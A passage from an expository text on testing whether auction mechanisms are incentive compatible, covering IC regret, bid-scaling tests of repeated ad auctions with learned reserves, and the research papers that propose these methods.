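A designer who is learning F has neither full knowledge nor honest samples. If she draws the lists from past reports, the partners' types come from her estimate while the agents' types come from F, so honesty is again only approximately optimal. The transformations also apply to only one round. In principle, a whole repeated mechanism can be treated as one large mechanism in which a type is a sequence of values, but ten possible values over 100 rounds give 10¹⁰⁰ types, and an agent learns her values one round at a time.

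### Measuring the gain in one round

A designer or a bidder can also test a mechanism directly. Milionis and Pires (2026), in *On testing the incentive compatibility of single-parameter allocation mechanisms*, ask how many trial runs this takes if the tester can set everybody's bids but can't see the code. Their test for the allocation rule fixes the rivals' bids at random, picks two bids for one agent, and checks that the higher bid does not get her a smaller allocation. If the rule would have to change on a share ε of all bid combinations to become truthful, the test finds a violation in about n/ε runs, where n is the number of bidders, ignoring logarithmic factors. With ten bidders and a share of 1 per cent, that is about 1,000 runs. If only one combination is bad, finding it takes on the order of a billion runs with 30 bidders who can each bid high or low.

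A second version of the test also checks payments. Both versions test for dominant-strategy truthfulness, so the half-price rule would fail the second even where it is exactly BIC.

Balcan and colleagues measure the average gain instead. The designer takes N samples of the agents' types and a grid of possible values and reports. For each pair of value and report, she averages what the lie would have gained against the sampled rivals, and the largest average is her estimate. A bidder's payoff jumps when her report passes a rival's, so the best lie could fall between grid points. They prove that these jumps are spread out enough to limit this error if values are not too concentrated. For a first-price auction with n bidders, the error is then on the order of n/√N, or 0.01 for ten bidders and a million samples, ignoring logarithms and a term that depends on F. The samples have to be true types,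 so past bids can be used only if the bidders had no reason to shade them.

A bidder knows her own value, so she can run the test herself. *Online Learning for Measuring Incentive Compatibility in Ad Auctions* (Feng, Schrijvers and Sodomka, 2019) defines IC regret as the most she could gain on average by bidding something other than her value. Suppose her value is 1 and she faces one rival whose bid is uniform between 0 and 1. She gains by bidding below her value in both a first-price auction and a second-price auction with a reserve set at half the highest bid, which the paper mentions as a real practice. Her IC regret is 0.25 in the first-price auction and only 0.025 in the second-price auction.

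Their algorithm divides each day's auctions into blocks. The bidder bids her value in one block and tries other bids in the rest, favouring those that have done well or that she has rarely tried. With 100 possible bids and 10,000 auctions a day, the error bound is about 0.06 after 30 days and 0.008 after 300, ignoring constants. In simulations of the generalized second-price auction, which search engines use, the algorithm did better than trying bids at random. The analysis assumes that all the auctions are independent draws from one distribution, whatever the bidder has bid before, so it does not cover a seller who learns from her bids.

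### Why a one-round test can miss steering

Suppose again that a buyer with uniform values faces a price of 1/2 today and, tomorrow, the revenue-maximizing price for today's reports. If she records only today's payoffs, her measured IC regret is zero. But if she multiplies all of today's reports by 0.9, she loses 0.0015 a round today and gains 0.026 a round tomorrow, because tomorrow's price falls to 0.45.

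A buyer who splits her traffic at random can't detect how her reports affect the next day's price by comparing the halves' payoffs, even over both days. If she scales half of her reports and leaves the other half honest, the seller pools them and charges both halves the same price the next day, even if the scaled reports have moved that price. In *Testing Incentive Compatibility in Display Ad Auctions* (2018), Sébastien Lahaie and colleagues found that such experiments are inconclusive unless the buyer's groups match the partitions for which the seller computes reserves, for example one per website.

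Munoz Medina, Lahaie and colleagues also warn, in *Statistical Tests of Incentive Compatibility in Display Ad Auctions*, against adding a constant to every bid. If a buyer bids 2 in 52 per cent of rounds and 1 in the rest, the best reserve against her bids is 2, which earns an average of 1.04 per round. If she adds 0.1 to every bid, a reserve of 1.1 earns 1.1 and a reserve of 2.1 earns 1.092, so the best reserve falls from 2 to 1.1 although she bid more. Multiplying all bids by the same factor multiplies the best reserve by that factor. Even with scaled bids, they note, a buyer may detect little if the seller's other business rules constrain the reserve.

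Yuan Deng and Lahaie developed a fuller test in *Testing Dynamic Incentive Compatibility in Display Ad Auctions* (2019). They proved that a mechanism is truthful for every discount factor exactly when each round is truthful on its own and an honest bidder's expected payoff does not depend on her past bids.

To check the first condition, the advertiser scales individual bids slightly up or down and calculates her payoff as if each bid were her value. In a truthful auction, this payoff rises with the bid at a rate equal to her chance of winning. In a first-price auction, it is always zero. To check the second condition, she scales all her bids in a group by one random factor for a day, bids honestly afterwards, and looks for a correlation between the factor and her later payoffs. A negative correlation suggests that the seller raises reserves after high bids, while a positive one suggests that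 the seller invites low bidders to fewer auctions.

Deng and Lahaie tried both tests on logged bids of one large advertiser, with simulated auction rules. Changing bids by 5 per cent, but not by 1 per cent, was enough to detect an auction that charged a mixture of 80 per cent second price and 20 per cent first price. Scaling a day's bids by up to 20 per cent revealed reserves learned from past bids, except in a pure first-price auction, where an honest bidder earns nothing whatever the reserve. The scaling cost the advertiser 3 to 4 per cent of that day's payoff.

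Deng, Lahaie and others later turned the idea into an index in *A Data-Driven Metric of Incentive Compatibility* (2020). It compares an agent's payoff when all her bids are scaled slightly up with her payoff when they are scaled slightly down, and it equals 1 for a truthful auction and 0 for a first-price auction. The version for repeated auctions adds the effect on later payoffs. For the buyer in the example, the one-round index is 1 and the two-day index is 1/3 if she cares equally about both days. On bids from Google's advertising exchange, revenue-maximising reserves learned from past bids lowered the index of a simulated second-price auction from 1 to 0.8, the same drop that mixing in 20 per cent of a first-price auction would cause. *Revenue-Incentive Tradeoffs in Dynamic Reserve Pricing* (2021) proposes reserve rules, modelled on the exponential mechanism, that let a seller trade revenue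 against such an index. Because the index only considers scaling bids up or down, it does not detect other lies, such as reporting 0.26 for every value below the price.

A test that scales bids also needs to allow for what the platform learns about rivals. The platform in *Auctions Meet Bandits* (2025) gives each advertiser a score that it updates from auction results. The main analysis assumes bidders care only about the current auction, which the researchers support with evidence from their data. In an appendix, they consider patient bidders. An established advertiser who expects to beat a newcomer narrowly may do better to let the newcomer win until the newcomer's score falls, and then return to honest bidding. The advertiser gains from the data the platform collects about the newcomer, but only after losing several auctions.

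Personal reserves would pass Deng and Lahaie's second condition, because a bidder's own bids never affect her own terms. The lottery with penalties and the epochs with test prices would fail it, because past reports change later rules, if only slightly or late. Honesty can still be optimal or nearly optimal for sufficiently impatient bidders, so a tester has to estimate the later gain from misreporting and weigh it against the immediate loss, using the bidder's discount factor. The test also has to run long enough to include a rule update. If the designer updates her rule every 1,000 rounds, a test that starts with an epoch and stops after 500 rounds will find no effect of past bids, however large the effect is after the update.
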